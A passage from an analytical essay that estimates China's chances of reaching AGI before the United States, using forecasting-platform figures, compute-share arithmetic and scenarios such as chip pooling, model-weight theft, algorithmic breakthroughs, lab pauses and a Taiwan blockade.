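Replacing the made-up weights with real forecasts gives totals between the two. In October 2026 the Metaculus median for the first general AI system to be publicly announced was November 2030, with a range of March 2028 to October 2036. If that range covers the middle half of the forecast, the weights are roughly 42%, 25% and 33%, and China's total is 17%. The June forecast, with a median of February 2033, gives weights of about 30%, 26% and 44% and a total of 21%. The median moved by more than two years between the two forecasts, but China's total changed by only four percentage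 points. FRI's median of 2050 would put most of the weight on the last period and bring the total much closer to 35%.

The 35% is the least certain input, and the totals depend heavily on it. The closest outside forecast is Metaculus' 25% chance that China will have the largest model in 2035. Using 25% for the last period lowers the totals to 9% and 18.5%.

Several developments would support giving China a higher chance of reaching AGI first the later AGI arrives. China's share of the world's new compute would have to grow for several years in a row, CXMT's yields would have to get closer to SK Hynix's, and Chinese toolmakers would have to deliver immersion scanners that factories use in volume. A slowdown in American chip purchases, from a lack of power or money, would also support it.

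So far the evidence on compute is unfavourable to China. Its share of owned compute has fallen, and Nvidia's output is growing about as fast as Huawei's would in an optimistic case. If this continues into the 2030s, 35% is probably too high unless compute turns out to matter less. The 5% for the next few years would be too low if a Chinese developer took the lead despite its shortage of chips, but every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has been American.

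### What could break the link from chips to arrival?

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier AI, but also writes that Chinese labs' models are not far behind in intelligence. Several events could further weaken the link between compute and model intelligence.

China could shorten its delay by pooling its chips, as Dean assumes. Suppose that Chinese developers use 6% to 9% of the world's compute, that the strongest of them has a third of this, and that the leading American company has 20% of the world's total. The American company then has 7 to 10 times as much compute as the strongest Chinese developer, which puts China about 8 to 10 months behind if compute grows 15x a year. If China put 90% of its compute into one project, the ratio would fall to between 2.5 and 4, and the delay to between 4 and 6 months. With Dean's larger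 figure for China's share, the delay would be only about 2 months.

Pooling would be harder in practice, because Chinese companies use many of their chips to serve customers, the chips sit in different places, and Beijing can't simply take over capacity rented in Malaysia. The United States could pool its compute too. Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* gave a 77% chance in April 2026 that one of the two countries would create a large national AI project by 2030, though apparently only seven people had traded. On Metaculus, 97 forecasters gave a government project an 11% chance of developing the first AGI. They may expect such projects to start too late, or to support private companies rather than replace them.

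China could run a frontier model without paying to train it if it stole the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave a chance of about two-thirds that someone would steal or leak a frontier lab's weights before 2030. That estimate came from only seven forecasters and includes leaks that have nothing to do with China.

China might reach AGI first by stealing an American model just before it becomes AGI and doing the last stage of training itself, though a shortage of chips would limit how many copies China could run to help with research. Stealing a finished AGI wouldn't make China first by most definitions, since an American developer would already have built it. In romeo's story, Chinese spies get an American company's code and algorithms but can't quickly reproduce a model that took six months to train on data from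 the company's users.

A new algorithm could make the existing gap in compute irrelevant by lowering the amount AGI needs. Suppose the best current method would take 10^29 operations and a new one takes a thousandth of that, or 10^26. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia could run the new method in under a month, if its chips worked together as well as assumed earlier. Both countries would then have enough compute, and which one reached AGI first would depend on who found the method and how long it stayed secret. American companies would still have an advantage in finding it, because they can run more experiments.

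American laboratories could also pause if they considered their newest systems unsafe. A six-month pause would be about as long as most measured leads, but China wouldn't necessarily catch up in that time. By scaling01's projection, Chinese models would need 11 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Chinese developers would also have no newer American models to learn from. If the American laboratories stopped releasing models but kept training them, their lead could grow without outsiders seeing it.

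A joint pause would preserve much of the existing order. But in October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave only a 16% chance, based on 22 forecasts, that both countries would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development in 2030.

Conflict over Taiwan would threaten American chip supply most directly, since TSMC makes Nvidia's logic dies. In romeo's story, a Chinese blockade in 2034 cuts the flow of new chips to the United States by 40%, even though much of the production has already moved there. A blockade in the next few years would probably cut it by more.

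The effect would be smaller at first because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. If the stock would normally grow from 100 units to 225 in a year, a 40% cut in new chips leaves 175. If effective compute grows 15x a year, that delays American developers by only about one month. Losing all new chips for a year would delay them by between three and four months, and the delay would grow each year the blockade lasted. China would probably lose foreign tools, spare parts and rented chips at the same time, so the conflict could slow both countries.
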